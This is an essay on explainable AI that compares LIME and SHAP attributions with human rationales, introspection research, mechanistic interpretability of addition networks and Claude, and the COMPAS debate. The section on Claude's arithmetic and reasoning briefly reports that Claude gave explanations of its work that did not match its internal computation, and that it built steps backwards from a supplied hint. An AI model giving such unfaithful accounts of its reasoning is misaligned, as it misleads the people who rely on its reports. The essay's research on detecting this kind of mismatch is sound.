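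*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger divergence when it compared ways of training BERT with the HateXplain marks, using the model's attention weights as the explanation. A method that directly trained the weights to match the marks had an IOU F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.141 for a method that used the marks only in a preliminary stage. The first method also had a better sufficiency score, but its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.417 compared with 0.479. A good match is expected when developers train an explanation to match human marks, so it is weak evidence about how the model decides.

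### What the marks record

People often disagree about which words to mark. Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 out of a possible 1 for the marks in HateXplain. All three workers marked several of the same words in one post about immigration, but only the worker who classified the post as offensive rather than as hate speech marked "idiot". Researchers often keep only the words that most people marked, so an attribution that matched one worker exactly could still lose points.

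The comparison also depends on what people were asked to do. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the worker who had classified a post to mark it, so some workers were justifying someone else's answer. In the study by Das and colleagues, participants sharpened what another person would need to see. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used two sets of marks on sentences from film reviews. For one set, the annotators received the correct answer before marking. For the other, they classified the sentences themselves, but Brandl and Eberle kept only the marks of those who answered correctly.

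These are reasonable ways to collect evidence for an answer, but the words that justify it may not be the ones that led the person to it.

Brandl and Eberle also applied gradient-based attribution methods to four language models. These methods tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens (a token is a word or other small piece of text), which people would be unlikely to mark. The attributions may be wrong, or these tokens may affect the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attribution can seem unreasonable and still be faithful.

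### Three sources of a mismatch

Suppose a reader and a classifier both judge the review "Spielberg's superb war film" to be positive. The reader marks "superb" as the reason, while the attribution method ranks "Spielberg's" as the most important word. If we compare only the top word from each, the overlap is zero. The table shows three situations that would produce this score.

| Explanation of the mismatch | Classifier relied on | Reader relied on | Whose judgement changes with the director's name |
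|---|---|---|---|
| They used different words | Spielberg's | superb | The classifier's |
| The attribution is wrong | superb | superb | Neither |
| The reader's mark is wrong | Spielberg's | Spielberg's | Both |

Suppose LIME attributes a classifier's positive label for a film review to "Spielberg", while a reader who also judged the review positive marks "superb" as the reason. The attribution and the mark are both accurate if the classifier and the reader used different words. The classifier may have learned from its training data that reviews mentioning Spielberg are usually positive. It is also possible that the reader's mark is wrong. The reader may have been swayed by admiration for Spielberg, but marked "superb" because it looks like a better reason. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the attribution and the mark are accurate, since both could be "superb" when the director's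 name had decided both judgements.

Changing the name would distinguish the three cases. A researcher could replace "Spielberg's" with the name of an unknown director and see whether the classifier's output changed. Testing people is harder, because reading one version affects how someone reads the other. The researcher could show the two versions to different groups and compare their ratings, but this would reveal only the name's average effect, not its effect on a particular reader.

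*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a sufficiency test, which could be applied here by giving the classifier only the marked words. The result would not show whether the classifier relies on those words when it reads the full text. It might recognise "superb" as positive when that is the only word, yet rely on the director's name when both are present.

### LIME-LLM

The same ambiguity affects *LIME-LLM*, a recent attempt to avoid the broken sentences that LIME creates by deleting words. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) choose which words to keep in each perturbation and have a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps with other words. The new words are meant to preserve the predicted class in half of the 20 perturbations and change it in the other half. A weighted linear model then gives each original word a coefficient, as in ordinary LIME.

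They tested the method on 150 texts that BERT had classified correctly: 50 sentences from film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain and 50 ungrammatical sentences. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Data | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
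|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Grammar | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

The paper describes these results as improvements in fidelity and faithfulness, but all its scores measure agreement with marked words. It reports no removal tests or tests with planted cues. In their discussion of limitations, Mihaila and colleagues say that they mainly aimed to assess agreement with human rationales, and that the method doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness. The gains are therefore evidence of plausibility. If BERT had relied on a word that no person would mark, an accurate explanation would have lost points.

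It is also unclear whether all the marks came from people. Those for hate speech came from HateXplain's workers. For the other two data sets, according to the main text, two people labelled the test sentences independently, but according to an appendix, two people verified marks generated by an earlier Claude model. If the appendix is right, part of LIME-LLM's score may reflect similarities between two related language models.

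The method may also favour the words that people would mark. When the language model is meant to change a text's class, the procedure tends to replace words predicted to affect the class, such as strong sentiment words. A word that is replaced in most of the texts that change class tends to get a large coefficient, even if a different replacement in the same text caused the change.

The scores for ordinary LIME are suspiciously low. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but an explanation with no signal should score about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255. On hate speech, LIME's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.234, while Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.747 for LIME with BERT on the same collection. The samples and trained classifiers differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

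One possible cause is the kernel width. The paper gives LIME's default as 0.75, but that is the default for tables, and the default for text is 25. If someone used 0.75 for text, a 20-word text with one word missing would get a weight of about 0.003 instead of 0.995. The regression would then depend almost entirely on the original text.

The comparison with integrated gradients avoids this problem, and LIME-LLM's lead there was much smaller, between 0.016 and 0.058. But on the precision-recall measure, integrated gradients did better for film reviews (0.483 to 0.425) and slightly better for hate speech (0.491 to 0.485).

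Fluent perturbations are still a sensible idea. The invented shortcut words that Bastings and colleagues planted in film reviews would be a better test of whether such perturbations make explanations more faithful. No person would mark those words as reasons, so a method could find them only by detecting what the classifier relies on.

### How well people know their own reasons

In the third row of the table about the Spielberg review, the reader's mark is wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of error for decades. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers examined four pairs of stockings laid out in a row, then said which pair was the best quality and why. All four pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position,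 and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the process that led to their judgement, and instead infer a reason from shared ideas about what would plausibly cause it. The inferred reason is right when the real cause is also a plausible one. On this view, a person's stated reason, like a feature attribution, can seem plausible without identifying what produced the decision.

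Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice if they received something they had not chosen. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 120 participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then usually handed them the chosen photograph, and sometimes asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

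Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the detection rate to no more than 26%. Many participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the swapped-in face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites such findings to argue that a person's or a language model's convincing account of a choice does not identify the source of that choice. The choice-blindness experiment supports a warning against trusting fluent reasons. But it doesn't show how often people are wrong about choices they really made, because the false reasons came from trials in which the experimenter had deceived them.

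Smith and Miller (1978) objected that participants in the stockings experiment could hardly know about effects that appear only when researchers compare many people. A shopper who looked at the stockings from left to right might correctly report that the last pair felt best, without knowing that being last had made it feel better. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that accuracy depends on how researchers obtain the report. People can describe what they are attending to during a task, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did it.

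Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have improved their access to their reasons or just helped them remember the face. In either case, people seem able to report more than they do when quickly asked for their reasons.

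*Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Participants made many choices between options that differed in several attributes, then reported how they had chosen. Each person made enough choices for the researchers to estimate how much weight that person had given each attribute, which makes this a fairer test than the stocking study. Compared with these estimates, people's reports were often accurate. As with LIME's coefficients, though, accurate weights show what a choice depended on but not necessarily the mental steps behind it.

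The words people mark as reasons for their judgements are an imperfect standard for checking feature attributions, and their reliability depends on the task and the question. People probably mark the right words more reliably when they have just compared a few obvious features than when something like position or familiarity has influenced them. An attribution that matches these marks poorly is not necessarily wrong, though it may be wrong even when the marks are also wrong.

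### Whether classifiers face a double standard

If people often misreport their reasons, it may seem unfair to demand accurate explanations from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge gives reasons that other people can assess, and nobody asks her for a record of her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should aim for the same level instead of describing the system's internal machinery.

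The argument is persuasive against a demand to disclose every weight in a network. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what counted against her and whether she can dispute it, and a list of millions of numbers would not help. But Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

There are practical reasons to expect more of a classifier than of a person. A lender may use the same program for thousands of applicants, so one hidden flaw can affect all of them. The lender can also easily check the program by running it again on altered applications, so it is fair to expect the lender to do so. A loan officer is much harder to check this way, because they would remember the first version and might answer differently as a result.

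Comparing LIME with people also does not excuse a false explanation. Suppose LIME lists low income as the main reason for refusing a loan, but the program relied on the applicant's postcode. She might spend a year increasing her income and be refused again. A loan officer who gave her the same false reason would have misled her just as badly.

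## What inspection of a model's internal computation adds

LIME uses only a classifier's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the network can also record the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them during the computation. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to recover the procedure that the network carries out.

### Finding, connecting and changing internal features

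The recorded numbers are hard to interpret on their own because a single neuron (a small unit of the network) often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that appear when the input has some recognisable property. These differ from the features in a LIME list, which are parts of the input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second model to reproduce the activity of Claude's neurons with 30 million internal features, few of which are active at once. They named features by reading texts that activated them and looking for what the texts had in common. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected one another, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

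One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the Texas features combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Claude also used some shortcut reasoning alongside these two steps.

The second model is a surrogate, like LIME's linear model, so these links might describe the surrogate and not Claude. Lindsey and colleagues treat the links as hypotheses and test them by changing Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features produced other state capitals. They had named and grouped the features before measuring these effects.

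LIME would probably give high weight to "Dallas" and "capital" in this prompt whether the model reached its answer through Texas or had memorised the whole sentence, because the answer depends on the same words in both cases. The swap distinguishes the two, since a memorised answer has no Texas step to change.

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their way of intervening guarantees that certain effects on other features will match the prediction. They give most weight to changes in the model's output.

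### A trigonometric method for addition

Researchers can inspect small networks more completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With 12 numbers, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Their version had 113 numbers, which makes it a classification task with 113 classes. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

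It learned to place each number on a circle, as the cosine and sine of an angle. It then used trigonometric identities to combine the two inputs, *a* and *b*, and gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, but on any one circle two wrong answers score 0.998. The network used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and added up the scores, since only the right answer scores high on all five.

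Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the network's errors much worse, while keeping only the five circles slightly improved its performance. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, and the accuracy did not change.

Inspecting the network during training also revealed a change of method that its error did not show at the time. The network first memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the trigonometric method was gradually taking over inside the network, but the error on both training and test pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on the test pairs jumped only later, as the memorised answers faded. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes these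 networks in the same way.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the "clock" and report that some networks use a different one, the "pizza". They trained their networks on 59 numbers, but the difference is easier to follow with 12. In the sum 10 + 3, with the numbers spaced 30° apart, 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, at (0, 1).

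The clock adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, the position of 1. The network gets there by multiplying coordinates:

- cosine of the total: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- sine of the total: −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, so the answer is 1.

The pizza instead averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15°. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, either at 15° or, as with 9 + 4, on the opposite side at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, again the position of 1.

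The network can double the angle approximately without multiplying any inputs. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues describe, it subtracts the size of one coordinate from the size of the other, which gives 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. Turning the axes by 45° and subtracting again gives 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27°, closer to the position of 1 than to that of any other number. Trained networks used a more complicated version of this step.

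Unlike the clock method, the pizza method fails when two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. With 12 numbers, this happens for both 10 + 4 and 9 + 3, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different answers. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and the networks compensate by using several circles.

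In one network, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles and compared the scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. This network's attention was fixed, so it had no easy way to multiply its inputs. The clock formula was the better fit for a similar network with ordinary attention.

Both networks add correctly, so an attribution method that uses only their final answers cannot distinguish them. Changing either number alone always changes the answer, so the method should attribute the answer equally to 10 and 3 in both networks.

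The scores behind the answers differ. The clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair, whereas the pizza multiplies that score by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is 0.26 for 10 + 3. A method that explains scores might therefore give the two networks different attributions. But if the clock had a last step that multiplied its scores by the same factor, the two networks' outputs would be identical for every pair. By the same-function argument, their attributions would be identical too, although the clock would still multiply coordinates and the pizza would still average them.

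### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to inspect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, an estimate in the nineties would leave only 95.

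When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. The table compares Claude's explanation with an attribution over the inputs and with the account of its internal computation.

| Type of account | What it gives for 36 + 59 | How to check it |
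|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Both numbers affect the answer | Change a number and see whether the answer changes |
| Self-report | Add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens | Compare it with the computation that produced 95 |
| Internal account | Estimate the size, find the last digit, combine them | Change the internal features and see whether the answer changes as predicted |

The input attribution is correct but fits almost any way of adding. The self-report describes the method schoolchildren use, which works but is not the one the researchers found in Claude. The model computes this report as a new output after it has given the answer. Like the reasons shoppers gave for choosing a pair of stockings, the report matches what people would expect to hear.

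### When stated reasons match the computation

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these written steps can accurately describe the model's internal computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features inside Claude for the square root of 64, which matched the step it had written. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When the researchers included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

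The case with the hint is the more convincing example of a false account, because the researchers could see the hint shaping the steps. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence, since their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. All three are also selected examples, so they show that written reasoning can be accurate or inaccurate, but not how often it is either.

### Attribution applied to internal features

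Tracing prompts by hand is slow, so an attribution method that could rank internal features automatically would help. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the October 2026 study mentioned earlier, tested SHAP for this purpose on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a few active features from a large set, provided 32,768 features from one layer.

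Researchers trained two small classifiers on features inside GPT-2 to separate positive from negative film reviews, and explained the classifiers with SHAP and other methods. They then changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. For 116 features, the sizes of SHAP's attributions correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the sizes of these effects. The signs of the attributions were not reliably related to the direction of the effects.

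For the non-linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for changing the features and measuring the effect.

In the same study, SHAP's results were near chance for removed words and better for inserted text. The removals did affect GPT-2, shifting its preference in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The researchers suggest that the effect of removing a word is spread over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. But a removal deleted only one emotional word, while an insertion added a whole clause, so part of the gap may also come from the amount of text that changed.

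SHAP explained the small classifiers, but the test measured GPT-2. The researchers did this to find out whether the attributions identify what matters to the language model. But a classifier may rely on features that GPT-2 does not use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", so SHAP could be right about the classifier and still fail the test. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using such a classifier as a stand-in for the language model than against SHAP itself.

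Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the extra classifier in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They studied language models' mistakes on standard tests using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the tag on the horse pictures. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token and a token that would have led to a correct answer. They then divided the difference between the two tokens' scores among the input words and the network's internal states.

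They could find a clear pair of tokens for only about a fifth of the 926 failures. The share ranged from 17% on long tasks to 41% on mathematics problems. Even when they found a clear pair, the attributions were informative in only some cases. The models were also small by current standards, with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

### Partial coverage and human labels

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of Claude's mechanisms. Their second model does not reproduce Claude's activity exactly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. It also takes Claude's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

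People also choose the names of the features. A feature labelled "Texas" may respond to something broader or narrower than the state, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough. The swap with California supports the label, because the output changed as expected if the names were right. If nobody has tested a feature in this way, its label rests only on someone's judgement that it fits the feature's examples.

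Even the small networks are only partly explained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by trying every possible input to one layer. They therefore knew what the layer did but had not explained how it did it. A user of LIME is in the same position with a whole classifier. The clock and the pizza also describe only networks that arrange the numbers in circles, which were 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers.

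### Whether only one account can be right

Researchers can also disagree about a network they have inspected thoroughly. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the neurons by the circle each neuron used and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the group they examined formed the same flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that both types use the same algorithm and that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

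*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also argues that the two types share a method. It describes both as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

Some of the disagreement arises because the two groups examined different parts of the networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed the summed inputs to the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues relied heavily on the final scores. The right answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the pizza network, and much less so in the clock network. Anyone who holds that both networks run the same algorithm has to treat this difference as a variation within that algorithm.

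Méloux and colleagues (2025) argued more generally that several internal accounts can fit the same network. Duplication is one way this could happen. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Suppose a network had two copies, each good enough to give the right answers alone. An account that described either copy alone would pass a test that kept that copy and removed everything else.

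Removing each copy in turn would expose this problem, because the network would keep working, showing that neither account is complete. Accounts may also differ only in their level of detail. "The network adds two points and finds the direction of the result" and a list of what every neuron contributes can both be true. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that even accounts that seem to conflict may belong to one family. A network of another design formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc, and they show mathematically that the disc is a flattened doughnut. Their work covers only modular addition.

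An experiment can also rule out one explanation without proving that another is the only possible one. If Claude had simply memorised the sentence about Dallas, replacing Texas with California inside the model should not have produced "Sacramento". Researchers may later find a better description of the steps between "Dallas" and "Austin", but it will have to explain that result too.

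## What it means for machine thinking to be similar to human thinking

Claude and a schoolchild both get 95 when they add 36 and 59, but they use different methods. Whether their thinking is similar depends on how detailed our description of it is.

### Three levels of description

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 proposal that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents the problem and what procedure it follows. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as neurons.

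*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the implementational level with Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand. If all three follow the same sorting method, they differ only at that level. The paper also treats Marr's computational level as a level of behaviour, which is a clearer name because the level covers which output goes with which input, not the steps between them.

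Brains and computers differ physically, so claims of similarity usually concern the other two levels, behaviour and procedure. LIME provides evidence only about behaviour, while inspecting a network can provide evidence about its procedure.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the levels of algorithm and implementation can be hard to separate in neural networks. The pizza network, for example, doubles an angle only approximately, in a way that suits the simple operations its neurons can perform. One researcher might call that approximation part of the algorithm, while another might call it a detail of the implementation.

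### Five kinds of similarity

Someone who says that a classifier thinks like a person may mean that it gives the same answers, makes the same errors, relies on the same cues, follows the same procedure or has the same reasons. The first three are similarities in behaviour.

Giving a person and a classifier the same items shows whether their answers match, but a good match reveals little about their errors. If each classifies 96% of a set of photographs correctly, they must agree on at least 92% of them, even if they never make the same mistake.

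To compare errors, researchers need items hard enough that people and the classifier both get many wrong. They can then measure error consistency and compare their wrong answers. But the same errors can come from different cues. Suppose the huskies that looked most like wolves were also the ones photographed in snow. A person misled by the dogs' grey coats and a classifier misled by the snow would mislabel the same animals.

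Changing one cue at a time shows whether a machine and a person depend on it in the same way. When Claude and a schoolchild add 36 and 59, changing any digit changes both their answers by the same amount, even though they use different procedures.

Showing that two procedures match requires evidence about their intermediate steps. Researchers can change a step inside a network, but with people they usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as response times. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of the evidence for the theory that people think by applying rules to symbols is weaker than it seemed, because modern neural networks behave similarly. The same-function argument therefore applies to people too, since their behaviour alone may not reveal their procedure.

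A person and a computer can follow the same procedure but differ in why they follow it. A judge might use pen and paper to apply a short rule for predicting rearrest, while a computer runs the same rule. If the judge uses the rule because she believes it is fair, she may stop when someone shows her that it isn't, but the computer will keep running it.

This suggests testing a reason by refuting it and seeing whether the judgement changes. A researcher could tell both a human reader and a language model that the reviewer meant "superb" sarcastically, then compare the effect on their verdicts. Comparing only their stated reasons would be misleading, since Claude explains addition as carrying the 1, just as a schoolchild does, but uses a different procedure.

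Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that LIME and SHAP can sometimes provide justifying reasons similar to those in a human expert's report. For example, they can help developers check whether gender unduly affected a decision. But the developers judge whether the decision was acceptable, and they can do so even if the classifier makes no such judgement.

### Whether a simplified explanation must be wrong

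Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation simpler than the black box model it explains must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and users cannot tell when, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

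This is a good argument against replacing the whole model with a surrogate, but an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. For example, "This program never reads the applicant's postcode" can be completely true without reproducing the program. A surrogate that fails for distant inputs may also be accurate near the input it explains. Where the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's, a user who has both can see the differences.

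Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can reproduce the model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, the commercial program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history.

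The regression assumed that each additional year of age had the same effect. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption. According to the COMPAS guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. At any age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with a first arrest at that age and no other risk factors. If the effect of age were constant, these scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, each year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

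A regression that fits a straight line to this curve will be systematically wrong at some ages. Because age and race are correlated in the data, it may attribute part of the error to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They could not confirm this, because the program is secret and they had no data on the 22 questions about work, education and substance abuse.

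The company replied that its guide gave only an informal description and did not discuss how the program transforms variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) objected that the description was an equation. The dispute establishes only that ProPublica's regression could not show which features COMPAS used, not that COMPAS is fair.

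The example applies less well to LIME. ProPublica had scores only for real defendants, whose age, record and race are correlated. LIME changes each feature independently, so its default version for tabular data will give race a coefficient near zero if race is not an input. The forest that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate COMPAS did have race as an input, so LIME could list race, but its explanations described the forest, not COMPAS. A coefficient of zero for race would not prove a program fair, since the program might use postcode as a substitute.

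Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Either name would be accurate for LIME's coefficients, which summarise how the classifier's outputs vary with each feature across the perturbations.

### When a simplification gives understanding

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that LIME can provide understanding even though its surrogate computes a different function from the classifier and sometimes gives different outputs. He points out that scientists also learn from idealisations, models that deliberately misrepresent something. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. In many conditions their interactions hardly affect the pressure, and ignoring them makes it easier to see what does. Similarly, a model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that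 reproduces asexually, to isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to work out with pen and paper. It gives some features zero influence, which indicates that they make no important difference. It also focuses on small changes, which he thinks are most useful to someone like a loan applicant who could slightly increase her income.

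This shows that a simplified explanation can provide understanding. Whether LIME's explanations do depends on the details, some of which count against it. Someone who knows the ideal gas law also knows when it is safe to ignore the interactions between molecules. A reader of a LIME list has no such guide. In the fit to all eight versions of "not good film", "good" and "film" both get a weight of zero, though only "film" is irrelevant. LIME also doesn't always focus on small changes, because its default kernel for tables is so wide. Fleisher himself concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, because different methods often disagree.

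In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks when an idealisation becomes deceptive. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. People needed to know how much each source contributed, and this simplification made the model overstate the farms' share.

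Sullivan tries out a strict standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which an idealisation may distort only things that make no difference to the result. One way to test this is to check whether the surrogate matches the classifier on every input. LIME's surrogate does not, and Sullivan notes that even a perfect match would not show which features mattered. Another test, which she calls elimination, removes features that the explanation treats as irrelevant:

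*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), for every *Y* contained in *I*

Here *b* is the black box, *X* is the full set of features, *I* is the set of supposedly irrelevant features, and *Y* is any subset of *I*. The decision should stay the same whichever subset is missing.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured this test. The sufficiency scores described earlier, on which LIME did well with Delaunay's triage notes, come close, but they are computed by removing all the supposedly irrelevant features at once. Elimination requires removing every combination of them, which means 1,023 separate removals for ten features. The list that gave "good" a coefficient of zero would fail, because removing that word alone changes the output.

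An explanation can also mislead because of how it is presented. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, when her gender had the largest effect on the decision. Sullivan would accept this if the lender made clear that it was only advice. Presenting it as the reason for the refusal would hide the main cause.

One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several imperfect methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and applicants might find them confusing. She thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

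By her standard, a LIME list can be a legitimate idealisation of how the classifier's output depends on its input, if someone tests the list and users know which changes to the input it covers. Even then, the list would not describe how the classifier reaches its output.

### Models that are readable by construction

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. An algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list from the Broward County data to predict arrest within two years:

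- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

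If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using this list, but they value that people can see what it does and criticise it. For example, anyone can see that it predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no criminal record.

Rudin also argues that complicated questionnaires lead to mistakes. COMPAS has more than 130 questions, so if people mistype 1% of the answers, over half of the questionnaires will contain an error. But the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, the company behind COMPAS, states that most of those questions do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent offences uses at most 26. At the same 1% error rate, about 23% of questionnaires would contain an error that could affect that score.

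A procedure that people can read may not resemble the way they think. A judge could apply the CORELS list, but she would probably not reach her own decisions that way. The list is still useful because researchers can compare it with a proposed account of her reasoning without first working out how the program decides.

Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on tables with meaningful columns. Simple models have more trouble matching complex ones on text and images. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues pointed out that many companies lack the expertise to build specialised readable models. Such models may also be less readable than they seem. For example, one kind of network answers questions through a series of named steps, such as "find" and "filter", but each step is itself a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

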